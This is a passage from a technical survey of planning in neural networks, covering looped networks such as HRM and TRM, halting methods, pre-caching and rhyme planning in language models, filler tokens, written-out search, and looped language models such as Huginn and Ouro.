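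The result implies much less about the boards researchers use. There are finitely many 10-by-10 levels, so a large enough network could in principle solve them all in a single pass. A smaller network might solve most of them, because the theory concerns the hardest levels, not typical ones. The result also isn't evidence against implicit planning in particular, since explicit search faces the same limit.

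The doubling method needs few layers but a lot of memory. A layout with 40 floor squares and four boxes has about 3.3 million arrangements. If each arrangement counts as a point, Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer could use only 62 layers to find out whether a solution exists. But it would also need about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ blank inputs as working space (n³, where n is the number of points).

### Memory

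An explicit search can keep adding positions to its tree until the computer runs out of memory, but a looped network has to reuse the same activations. The DRC(3,3), the recurrent Sokoban network, carries 64 numbers per square in each of its three modules, or 19,200 numbers on a 10-by-10 board.

With four moves available at each step, a complete tree contains 21,845 positions after seven moves and 87,381 after eight. Identifying one of 3.3 million arrangements takes 22 bits. Even if every number in the DRC's memory held 32 useful bits, the memory could hold only about 28,000 arrangements, too few for the eight-move tree, and solutions often take 30 moves or more. In practice the limit is much lower, because a network needs to store information in a form its layers can use. MCTSnets, the network modelled on tree search, used 128 numbers per position. At that rate the DRC could store 150 positions.

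A network can save memory by merging states, which means storing a position only once even when many sequences of moves lead to it. This is enough for a maze, but in Sokoban it still leaves 3.3 million states to store.

Another way is to represent the boxes separately and update them in parallel. Four boxes can be arranged on 40 squares in 91,390 ways, but four separate maps of 40 squares have only 160 entries. The DRC saves even more by putting all the boxes' routes on shared grids.

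A network can also overwrite its earlier work. Depth-first search, a standard method, stores only the line of moves it is examining, and when it reaches a dead end it backs up and tries another move. A line of 50 positions takes about 1,100 bits. Storing only this line saves memory but can take more time, because the program keeps no record of the positions it has rejected and may examine the same one many times. A network can go further and keep just one complete guess, which it revises on every repetition.

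### Why more iterations can hurt

Training usually runs a looped network for a set number of iterations and scores the answer at the end. This doesn't control what the network does if it runs for longer. It might learn a routine that works only for the set number of iterations, or lose a little information in each one. If every iteration preserved 99% of what the network had encoded about a maze, 74% would remain after 30 iterations but only 0.004% after 1,000.

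Running a network for somewhat more iterations than it was trained with can still work well. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained networks on 50,000 mazes of 9 by 9 and tested them on mazes of 13 by 13. A network trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the larger mazes when run for 20 iterations and more than 70% when run for 25.

Schwarzschild and colleagues found the same pattern with prefix sums, where each output bit records whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Networks trained on 32-bit strings with 10 iterations solved 31% of 40-bit strings in 10 iterations, and extra iterations raised accuracy above 90%. Feedforward networks did much worse even when each of their outputs could draw on as many input bits, so the recurrent networks did not improve merely because extra iterations let information travel further. The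 researchers took each answer from the iteration at which the network was most confident, which hides some of the accuracy lost by running too long.

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, called that damage "overthinking" and made two changes to prevent it. The earlier networks received the maze only at the start. The new ones receive it on every iteration, a change the researchers call recall:

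without recall: hₖ = f(hₖ₋₁)

with recall: hₖ = f(hₖ₋₁, x)

The DRC has recall too, since it receives the picture of the board on every tick.

The other change is progressive loss. The algorithm runs the network for a random number of iterations, say 12, and treats the result as a new starting point. It then runs a further random number, say 9, and trains the network only on what it does in those 9. The network cannot rely on knowing which iteration it is on, so it has to learn an update that improves a partial solution at any stage. The full training loss is

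loss = (1 − α) · (error after a full run) + α · (error after the random run)

where α sets the balance between the two.

After training on 9-by-9 mazes with at most 30 iterations, networks with both changes solved 97% of 59-by-59 mazes. Networks with recall alone solved 83%, and networks without recall failed. The networks with both changes also solved 74 of 100 mazes of 201 by 201, using 2,000 iterations, equivalent to about 10,000 layers.

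In another test, Bansal and colleagues ran a network with recall on one maze for 50 iterations, then replaced its activations with those from a different maze. The network still solved the original maze, which remained its input. When they instead set all the activations to zero after 50 iterations, the network started over and solved the maze. A network can therefore recover from an error in its activations as long as it still receives the problem as input.

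These networks may not have learned a general method for finding routes. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) retested one and confirmed that it could solve very large mazes, including all 100 of their 99-by-99 test mazes. But every maze in its training had no loops and only one path leading out of the start. When more than one path could lead out of the start, accuracy on 9-by-9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%. Adding loops also lowered accuracy sharply, and running the network for more than 30 iterations on those mazes made no difference.

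The network's answers matched those of a simple procedure, dead-end filling, on 98.8% of about 143,000 mazes. Dead-end filling repeatedly fills in any square with only one open neighbour, except the start and the goal. In a maze without loops, this leaves only the solution. The procedure never generates or compares routes, so a network could improve greatly with extra iterations without planning in the sense Bush and colleagues use. The match is not exact because the network can fail when the start has several exits, and dead-end filling still works there.

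### Small networks that revise their answers

In 2025, two small looped networks attracted attention by learning hard puzzles from about 1,000 examples, which their training multiplied by shuffling, rotating or recolouring them. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced HRM, which has 27 million weights in two four-layer transformers. One updates a fast state z_L and the other a slow state z_H:

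z_L ← f_L(z_L + z_H + x), twice

z_H ← f_H(z_L + z_H), once

In each segment, HRM does this twice and then reads an answer from the slow state. The next segment starts from the states the last one left, and HRM can run up to 16 segments, for a total of 384 layers of computation. Training scores the answer after every segment but backpropagates through only the last update of each state.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaced this with the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which uses one two-layer network for both jobs. TRM keeps a proposed answer y and a set of intermediate results z. It updates z six times using the puzzle, y and z, then updates y once. It runs this cycle three times per segment.

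| Puzzles | Network of HRM's size, one pass | HRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme (very hard Sudokus) | 0% | 55.0% | 87.4% |
| Maze-Hard (30-by-30 mazes with routes of more than 110 steps) | 0% | 74.5% | 85.3% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (infer a rule from examples of coloured grids) | 21.0% | 40.3% | 44.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (a harder version) | 0% | 5.0% | 7.8% |

TRM's best Sudoku version has 5 million weights, and the version for the other puzzles has 7 million. On Sudoku, most of its lead came from tracing the effect of the weights through all seven updates in the last round. With HRM's shortcut, TRM scored 56.5%. A four-layer network with fewer repetitions scored 79.5%, less than the two-layer one. More repetition in training did not always help, as accuracy peaked at 42 layers per segment and fell to 84.2% at 72. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that small looped networks do well because they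 overfit less on so few examples, but has no theory to explain it.

The maze scores need correcting because TRM's training data used inconsistent rules for choosing between equally short routes (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026, *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*). With consistent rules, TRM's best score rose to 94.5%.

### Where the gains come from

HRM's designers attributed its success to its two levels, which they compared to fast and slow processing in the brain. Independent tests found that the levels matter little. Poggio Lab at MIT reports that eight ordinary layers, run repeatedly, do about as well as HRM on Sudoku. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, replaced HRM with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the training procedure the same. The transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM (*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, 2025).

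Repeated segments mattered much more. Going from one segment to two raised HRM's ARC-AGI-1 score by 13 points, and using eight doubled the one-segment score. Much of this gain came from better weights produced by the extra computation during training, as with MuZero. When ARC Prize trained a model with up to 16 segments and then ran it with only one, it scored more than 15 points higher than a model trained with one segment. Running more segments at test time added less.

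HRM also learned the rules of specific ARC-AGI puzzles during training, from the worked examples that come with each test puzzle. It scored 31% when trained on those examples alone, compared with 41% when trained on the full set. The 41% score is therefore weak evidence that HRM can work out a new rule by computing for longer.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) examined what changes inside HRM from one segment to the next. In Sudoku, HRM gradually corrected its answer, while networks without this repetition still had more than 30 of the 81 cells wrong. Freezing the slow state near the start lowered the share of correct cells by 9.1 percentage points. In mazes, the answer mostly settled after the first update.

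Probes could detect whether an answer broke the rules, or whether a route reached the goal, with about 90% accuracy. But removing the directions that the probes used did no more damage than removing random ones. These results are evidence that HRM represents these facts, but not that it computes with them in the form the probes found. The evidence for planning is much stronger in the Sokoban network, where changing a few arrows made the agent take another route. Sudoku does not involve choosing actions by their consequences, so success there shows that repetition can improve an answer, but not that the network plans.

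### More computation at test time in the 2026 models

The network of Glass and colleagues, called STRM, has a single state, in which some activations change quickly and others slowly. Each follows a running average:

s ← (1 − a)·s + a·f(s + x)

The formula leaves out a rescaling of s. The rate a is 1 for the fastest activations, which the network replaces at every update, and 1/49 for the slowest. The network computes its answer from only the slower half of the activations. Without the averaging, it solved 99.3% of its training Sudokus but only 55.0% of new ones.

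After training with up to 16 segments, STRM improved steadily when it ran for longer with the same weights.

| Segments at test time | New Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| 8 | 85.1% |
| 16 | 91.2% |
| 32 | 94.8% |
| 64 | 96.7% |

This is a clear example of the third claim, that more computation at test time improves a network's choice. The first doubling removed about 41% of the errors, and the last removed about 37%.

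Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* that TRM also solves more hard Sudokus when it runs past its usual 16 segments. TRM needs only the first few segments for most mazes and easy Sudokus, so extra segments help little there. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) compared several designs in six domains and also found that extra test-time computation helped in only some of the domains.

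Running extra loops at test time can make up for training with fewer loops. *Recursive Scaling in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) describes networks that fill in a Sudoku over several rounds and loop their layers within each round. With five rounds, a network trained with two loops produced valid grids 83.2% of the time. Running it with three loops at test time raised this to 91.6%, close to the 92.4% reached by a network trained with three.

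Running longer does not help a network that has settled on a wrong answer. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) argue that HRM often works more by guessing than by step-by-step reasoning, and that it can get stuck in this way. Adding random noise can free it. Some successors to TRM run many noisy copies and pick one answer, which has raised Sudoku accuracy to 98.75%. The gain in those systems comes partly from a separate procedure that compares the candidates, not only from longer computation within one network.

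### When reward teaches an agent to think first

HRM and TRM are trained on correct answers, with no penalty for extra segments, whereas an agent that learns from reward has to give something up if it waits. Hanna and Corrado prove that an optimal policy never spends a step on thinking. They argue that training can still produce thinking because a thinking step can help a policy that is not yet optimal.

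Hanna and Corrado describe the problem as a thought MDP. This extends a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard formal description of states, actions and rewards, by adding a thought state τ to the ordinary state s. A thought action changes τ but gives no reward and leaves s unchanged. The agent chooses its next action based on both s and τ, so changing τ can change its behaviour.

When training improves the policy, it switches from acting to thinking only if

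γ · v(s, τ′) > q(s, τ, a) for every ordinary action a

Here τ′ is the thought state after thinking, v(s, τ′) is the expected reward from there, and q(s, τ, a) is the expected reward from taking action a now and then following the old policy. Suppose γ is 0.9, the best immediate action is worth 5, and one thought would lead to behaviour worth 6. Thinking is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, which is more than 5, so the policy learns to think. A second thought that raised the 6 to 6.3 would be worth 0.9 × 6.3 = 5.67, which is less than the 6 from acting after the first thought, so the agent should stop after one.

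The condition can hold only if the policy already behaves better in some thought states than in others. To test this, Hanna and Corrado trained an agent on a 5-by-5 grid to go to the lower right corner after the signal A and to the upper left corner after B. The agent could also produce these signals itself. They then rewarded it for visiting the lower right corner and then the upper left. It learned to output A, walk to the first corner, then output B and walk to the second. An agent with the same early training but no access to the signals learned much more slowly, and agents without early training did not learn the task.

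The researchers also checked whether language models start with useful thought states. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, added five four-digit numbers correctly 5% of the time, and 96% when the prompt included the partial sums. The researchers had worked out those sums themselves, so the result shows that a good thought state helps the model but doesn't show that the model would find one.

The analysis assumes that rewards are never negative, since otherwise an agent might think just to postpone a penalty. It also assumes that the environment doesn't change while the agent thinks, which is true in Sokoban but not when driving a car.

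### Deciding when to stop

Adaptive computation time (ACT), which Alex Graves introduced in 2016, has the network produce a halting value after each step. The network stops when the values add up to about 1, and its output is an average of its states, weighted by those values. If the first three values are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, the total passes 1 at the third step, so the weights are 0.1, 0.5 and the remaining 0.4. Training adds a small penalty for each step to discourage unnecessary steps.

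Averaging is awkward when early and late states favour different moves. PonderNet, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2021, treats stopping as a matter of chance instead. At step n the network outputs λₙ, the probability of stopping now if it has not stopped already. The probability that it stops at exactly step n is

pₙ = λₙ · (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₙ₋₁)

With the same values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, the network stops at the first step with probability 0.1, at the second with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and at the third with probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. It goes on to a fourth step with probability 0.09. Training weights the error of each step's answer by pₙ, so each answer has to be correct by itself. Another term in the loss keeps the number of steps near a chosen average. Bansal and colleagues note that PonderNet did better than ACT on prefix sums longer than those in training.

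Penalising a network for taking longer can make it worse at harder problems. When Bansal and colleagues did this to their maze networks in a preliminary test, the networks still solved 93.8% of 33-by-33 mazes but none of the 59-by-59 mazes.

TRM's halting rule is simpler. The model learns to predict whether its current answer is completely correct, and training moves on to another puzzle when the predicted probability exceeds 50%. Jolicoeur-Martineau used the rule only in training, where it leaves time for more puzzles, and ran all 16 segments in tests. The prediction can also help choose between answers. In *Speed is Confidence* (2026), Dillon ran several TRMs on the same Sudoku and took the answer of whichever halted first. This raised accuracy from about 86% for a single model to 97%.

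A program can also stop a network when its state converges, meaning that the change from one iteration to the next falls below a small threshold ε:

‖hₖ − hₖ₋₁‖ < ε

This requires no halting output, but some networks never meet the condition. Knutson and colleagues found mazes for which a network's state kept alternating between two points, so the change from one step to the next never shrank, even though its answer stayed correct. The program could avoid this by checking whether the answer, instead of the state, has stopped changing, as Looped Actor does with its action probabilities.

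A network can also converge on a wrong answer. Glass and colleagues took two networks designed to settle at a fixed point and trained them on the same 1,000 Sudokus as STRM. At their best, the two networks solved 71.1% and 73.6% of new puzzles, while STRM solved 92.1%. The two networks' designers had reported scores above 94%, but with more training puzzles or far more computation per puzzle.

If extra iterations do no harm, the designer can omit the stopping rule and run the network for a large fixed number of iterations, as Bansal and colleagues recommend for their maze networks. This wastes computation on easy mazes but avoids the risk of stopping too soon.

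Deciding when to stop computing is harder for an agent in a game than for a puzzle solver. TRM can learn when to halt because training supplies the correct answer to every puzzle, but a Sokoban agent learns only from the reward that follows its moves. It would have to estimate whether more computation would improve its next move enough to justify the delay. The DRC has no halting output, so it can compute for longer before a difficult push only by pacing or making other harmless moves.

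## Ordinary language models: silent look-ahead, filler tokens and written-out search

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and runs one forward pass to choose each. Every extra token brings another pass, so the model does not have to pace to gain computing time, as the Sokoban agent does. Each pass can use attention to read activations from earlier passes. A model can therefore prepare for a later word silently, by computing activations that later passes can use, or openly, by writing out intermediate steps.

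### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Language models learn to predict the next token of existing text, so it is not obvious why they would prepare for tokens further ahead. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposes two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something it doesn't need for the next token because it may help with a later one. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and the results happen to be useful for later tokens too. For instance, working out that a story takes place in a hospital helps the model predict both the next word and the word "nurse" ten words later.

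Training can reward pre-caching because each pass affects later predictions as well as its own. If ℓᵢ is the prediction error at position i, and θᵢ stands for the weights as the model uses them there, then ordinary training adjusts the weights according to

∂ℓᵢ/∂θᵢ + ∂ℓᵢ₊₁/∂θᵢ + … + ∂ℓₙ/∂θᵢ

added up over all positions. The first term improves the current prediction, and the others improve later ones. Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models by deleting every term except the first. A myopic model can still read the activations of earlier passes, but training never shapes those activations for later use. If it does much worse than an ordinary model, the ordinary model must be gaining from pre-caching.

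The first test used an artificial task. The model reads a series of random numbers and usually has to repeat the latest one, but occasionally has to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers x. A two-layer transformer can do this well if it computes each sine as the number arrives and adds them up later. Always answering zero gives an error of 1.26. The ordinary models had errors between 0.003 and 0.096, while the myopic models had errors between 0.97 and 1.26. Ordinary models learned to pre-cache even when only 1% of positions required the sum, so that any given sine had about a 90% chance of never being used.

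On ordinary text, the difference was much smaller. A 124-million-weight GPT-2 model had a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, so the ordinary model gave the correct token about 13% more probability on average. A model that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. Pre-caching therefore accounted for only about 6% of the benefit of context, and breadcrumbs for the rest. The gap grew with size in models of up to 2.8 billion weights. Those models all started from ordinary pretrained weights, so the myopic versions may have kept some pre-caching, which would make the measured gap too small.

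*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also favours the breadcrumbs explanation. It reports that a linear map trained to predict tokens several places ahead from the activations of Gemma 2, an open Google model, relied less on pre-cached features than on others. This is good evidence about why future tokens can be read from activations, but weaker evidence about whether models prepare for them, because a pre-cached result can be useful without predicting any token by itself, like a carried digit in long multiplication.

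How far ahead a model prepares also seems to depend on the text. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compared small models trained on artificial grammars with others trained to find paths. Before the first output token, the computation in the grammar task contained information mainly about the next few tokens, while in the path task it also contained a good deal about later steps. Ma and Rui found that in general text, probes predicting the token eight positions ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The probes did far better on rhyming couplets, where the rhyme comes about eight tokens after the line break. Rhyme is a useful test because the model can predict roughly where the constrained word will fall and has several words to prepare for it.

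### Planning a rhyme

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To test whether the model had chosen the rhyme before writing the line or looked for one only at the end, the researchers broke its activations into 30 million features, a method Lin and colleagues later applied to a chess network, and traced which features had contributed to "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

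Changing these features changed the line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model changed the earlier words as well as the ending, dropping the comparison and writing "His hunger was a powerful habit". TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that suppressing the feature for the rhyming sound produced "jaguar". In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted a feature for an unrelated word at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

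These results meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning, because the representation of a later word affected both that word and the words leading up to it. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either the model does not always plan or their tool misses some plans. *Planning or Improvisation?* adds that the study is hard to repeat exactly because it does not report how strong its interventions were.

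Anthropic has since repeated the carrot example on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of the model to describe its activations in English and another to turn the description back into activations. The description at the line break mentioned "rabbit" and "habit". They edited it to say "mouse" and "house", converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations at the line break. When the added difference was strong enough, the model ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, with the two words about equally common. Some of the other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The test covers only one poem. Because such descriptions often contain false details,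 the intervention is better evidence than the description.

### Rhymes in open models

Results from open models are more mixed. *What's the plan?* reports tests on 23 of them, with 1 to 32 billion weights. The researchers averaged a model's activations over many lines that rhyme with, say, "sing", and over many that rhyme with "light". They then added the difference between the two averages to the model's activations at the last word of a new first line. This shifted the rhyme to the new sound in every model, usually about as often as the model rhymed without this change.

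A model could produce that result without planning. Changing the activations on "sing" is much like changing the word itself, and a model that improvises would use that word to find a rhyme at the end of the line. The researchers therefore deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. It chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, both for ordinary lines and for lines written under the intervention. One line steered towards "light" reads "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The words before the rhyme evidently prepared for it, though the preparation may have begun only a few words before the end.

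Hanna and Ameisen's analysis of Qwen-3 models suggests that this is what usually happens. The models write most of the second line with little regard to the rhyme. Features that detect the approaching end of the line then make the model attend back to the end of the first line and fetch the rhyming sound. When the researchers changed the features for that sound, the larger models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. But the words before the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did. In a minority of couplets, the 14-billion-weight model had an active feature for a specific word, such as "night", slightly in advance and used it to set up a short phrase, such as "in the night".

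A few open models move information about the rhyme to the line break, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does. When Ma and Rui swapped activations at the line break in layer 33, Gemma-3-27B used the new rhyme in 63% of lines. In the early layers, the swap worked at the rhyming word instead, so the information seems to move to the line break around layer 30. Five attention heads carry most of it. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B are larger but did not switch, so size alone does not determine where a model keeps the rhyme.

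The clearest negative result comes from Gemma 2 2B. *Planning or Improvisation?* reports an experiment that inserted an alternative rhyme word at the line break and then let the model write the whole line. In 703 of 720 lines, the inserted word appeared at the start of the line and had no lasting effect on the rhyme. Another test replaced all of the model's activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The model adopted that rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. This test did not depend on finding the right features, so the result cannot be due to a plan that the feature-finding tool missed. The model may not need to plan at the line break, since it can look back at the first line at any later point.

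Planning one word ahead is more common. In Hanna and Ameisen's test of "a" and "an", Qwen-3 models with up to 1.7 billion weights always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-weight model chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time. Switching off the larger model's features for the coming noun made it less likely to write "an" where "an" was correct. Multiplying such features by five in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights made them choose "an" more often where they had previously failed. In a related test, smaller models given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" sometimes continued "are 1 dog". They produced the right number but had not used it to choose the verb.

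Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on models to plan. A model that predicts "a" where the text has "an" incurs a small loss on that token, but it makes its next prediction from the correct "an" in the training text. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own writing has to continue from its mistakes, so it may face more pressure to plan.

### Several steps without written reasoning

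A model can also carry out several steps silently before answering. It may only be recalling facts in sequence rather than planning, but planning also requires using one result to compute the next. Questions that need several such steps therefore test how much sequential work a model can do in one forward pass.

To answer "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", a language model has to retrieve Nikola Tesla's age at death, 86, and then the element with that atomic number, radon. If it must answer immediately, it has to retrieve 86 in a layer early enough for later layers to look up the element. If the second fact is stored only in layers that the computation has already passed, the model will fail even though its weights contain both facts.

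A model can answer a two-step question correctly without taking both steps. Yang, Kassner and colleagues illustrate this in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* with a question asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "the United States" because her name and that country often appear together. They therefore excluded questions where the name and the answer might have occurred together in training.

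*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) ruled out shortcuts by teaching models invented facts. Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts without writing out the step between them, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Models can therefore reason silently in two steps, but not with every pair of facts they have learned. A review of Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes further evidence of silent two-step reasoning. When Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it activates features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, it answered "Sacramento".

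Newer models do better. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (January 2026) reports scores on a new set of questions about real facts, which the models had to answer immediately.

| Model | Two-step questions | Three-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |

Opus 4 did better than the more recent Opus 4.5, so this ability does not improve with every release. The scores fall roughly as they would if each additional step were about as likely to succeed as the one before. A two-step question requires one link between facts, and a three-step question requires two. For Gemini, 60% of 60% is 36%, close to its actual score of 34%. The same calculation for Opus 4 gives about 10%, slightly above its actual score. The comparison is rough because the two sets of questions use different facts.

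A model can save sequential steps by working in parallel. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one group of features estimates that the sum is near 92, while another determines that it must end in 5. Later features combine these results to give 95. This differs from the method people learn at school, which carries a digit from one column to the next. On harder problems, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of relatively easy competition mathematics questions when it had to answer without written reasoning.

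### Filler and pause tokens

A model can do more computation before it answers even if it writes nothing useful. The user can put filler, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer. A pause token is a special filler symbol that the model is trained with. The model processes each filler position through all its layers, drawing on the question, and can use the resulting activations when it produces the answer. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that filler placed before the question would not help, because no position can use information from later positions.

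Filler tokens add parallel computation. Suppose the task is to determine whether any three of twelve numbers add up to zero. There are 220 possible groups of three, and each group's sum can be computed independently. The model can check different groups at different filler positions at the same time, and then only has to compute at the answer position whether any check succeeded.

Filler tokens do not make the computation deeper. A position's activations in layer 10 can depend on other positions only through their activations in earlier layers. Information can move from one filler token to another, but each move takes a layer. In a model with 60 layers, no chain of dependent calculations can be longer than 60 layers, however many filler tokens there are.

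Writing out an intermediate result lets the model use all its layers again for the next step. Once the model has written "86" in the Tesla question, the next pass receives that number in its first layer and has all 60 layers to find the element. If a model writes ten one-token intermediate results and then an answer, the chain of computation can be up to 11 × 60 = 660 layers long. However, a token carries very little information. Choosing one of 100,000 possible tokens conveys about 17 bits, while the activations behind it contain thousands of numbers.

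Extra width can still help with some sequential problems. For example, filler tokens can serve as the blank inputs in Merrill and Sabharwal's method for finding paths.

A model has to learn to use the extra positions. Small transformers trained to use dots in place of written reasoning have matched its performance on certain artificial tasks, but they needed training examples that showed which parallel calculations to make. Wu and colleagues found evidence that this ability depends on pre-caching. This makes sense because predicting the next dot requires no calculation, so any useful calculation at a dot must serve later predictions. Goyal and colleagues (2023) found gains on eight tasks in a 1-billion-weight model trained with pause tokens from start to finish.

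The earlier models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did equally well with and without filler tokens on common question-answering and mathematics tests. But filler raised Opus 4.5's score on the competition problems from 45% to 51%, and repeating the question several times had the same effect. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog found no significant improvement in DeepSeek v3, however.

The extra computation therefore helped Opus 4.5, but this is not evidence that the model plans. Nobody has shown what the model computes at the filler positions in those problems. It could be checking several methods at once or recalling more facts.

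### Writing out a search

Written reasoning can also record a search. Searchformer, which Lehnert and colleagues at Meta introduced in 2024, is a transformer that learned to write out the steps of A\*, a conventional search algorithm. In a maze, an entry such as "create 0 1 c1 c2" adds the square at column 0, row 1 to the list of squares to examine, and records that the search reached it in 1 step and that the goal is an estimated 2 steps away. A "close" entry marks a square as examined. When the search reaches the goal, the model writes the route.

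Lehnert and colleagues first trained the network on records of searches by an A\* program. They then had it write several searches for each training puzzle and trained it further on the shortest one that ended in an optimal solution. The final network found optimal solutions to 93.7% of new Sokoban puzzles, with up to 26.8% fewer search steps than the original A\* program. It had partly replaced search with learned judgement about which positions to skip, a form of amortisation. It did not save computation overall, because each written step takes several passes through a large network, while an ordinary program needs only a few operations.

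Writing the search down helped the network learn. Models trained to write only the solution did much worse, even with five to ten times as many weights and ten times as much training data. A solution-only model has to do most of the search before its first move, within the depth of one pass, whereas Searchformer can spread the work over hundreds of passes and keep its list of positions in the text.

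Schultz and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested both a separate search program and written-out search in chess, Chess960, Connect Four and Hex. They trained a language model on game data to track the board, list the legal moves and estimate their values. In external search, a Monte Carlo tree search program selects which moves to explore and uses the language model to predict the resulting position and estimate how good it is, so no game engine is needed to supply the rules. In internal search, the language model writes out a search tree as text and then gives its move. Both methods made the model substantially stronger, and with search it reached grandmaster level in chess while examining far fewer positions per move than conventional engines do.

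DeepMind's "internal" search differs from implicit planning because the simulated positions appear in the text. It helps to ask separately what predicts each position, what decides where to search next, and where the results are stored.

| System | Predicts the next position | Decides what to examine next | Stores the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schultz and colleagues' external search | Language model | Tree-search program | The program's tree |
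| Schultz and colleagues' internal search | Language model | Language model | Text |
| Searchformer | Transformer | Transformer | Text |
| Silent planning of a rhyme | No simulated text | Language model | Activations |

External search is fully explicit planning. It resembles MuZero's search, but uses a language model instead of the learned model and a readable board instead of the latent state. Searchformer and internal search have explicit states but implicit control. A reader can see every position they write out, but the selection of the next entry happens in the network's activations, where many possibilities may be rejected without being written down. In Searchformer, A\* runs as a separate search program only during training, much as tree search does for a chess network that later plays without it.

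A written search is easier to check than a silent one. A program can test whether each written position follows from the last and whether the final move has the best score in the tree. But researchers would still have to intervene to find out whether the model used the tree, for example by changing the score of one branch and seeing whether the model chooses a different move. Such tests are necessary because, in Chen and colleagues' experiments on four-in-a-row, the models' moves depended little on the deeper lines they had written.

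## Language models that loop their layers or reason in vectors

An ordinary language model has to write a token before it can run an intermediate result through all its layers again. Some newer models avoid this. A recurrent-depth model runs a block of layers several times before each token. A model that reasons in vectors uses the activations from the end of one pass as the input to the next, in place of a written token. Both designs let a model do more sequential computation without writing it down, which might allow more implicit planning but could also make the model's reasoning harder to supervise.

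### Repeating a block of layers

In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) describe Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion weights in only eight layers. If x is the text so far and r is the number of loops, the model computes

e = P(x)

s₀ = random numbers

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1, 2, …, r

p = C(sᵣ)

P is the first two layers, which turn the text into activations e. R is a block of four layers that the model repeats, and C is the last two layers, which turn the final state into probabilities p for the next token. R receives e on every loop, just as the maze networks of Bansal and colleagues receive their input on every loop. With r loops, the computation is 2 + 4r + 2 layers deep, so 32 loops give 132 layers without any new weights.

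Huginn normally starts each token from a new random state instead of carrying s forward. It does keep keys and values, the numbers each layer computes so that later tokens can attend to earlier ones. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that a looped model normally stores a separate set for every loop, so its memory use and delay grow with the number of loops. Huginn can save memory by keeping only four sets and overwriting the oldest, which did not lower its score on a conversation test.

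Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops at random during training, averaging about 32, so that the model would work at different depths. To save computation, they backpropagated through only the last eight loops. Training still took nearly as much computation per token as training an ordinary model with 32 billion weights.

The first two attempts to train the looped model failed. In one, the repeated block mixed the tokens together until every token had the same activations. The other showed that a looped network may not learn to use its loops. The model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so it predicted text just as well after 1 loop as after 32.

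Ouro, a family of models from a team led by ByteDance, repeats its entire stack of layers up to four times. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write M for the stack and h for its activations:

h⁽ᵗ⁾ = M(h⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾)

p⁽ᵗ⁾ = output(h⁽ᵗ⁾)

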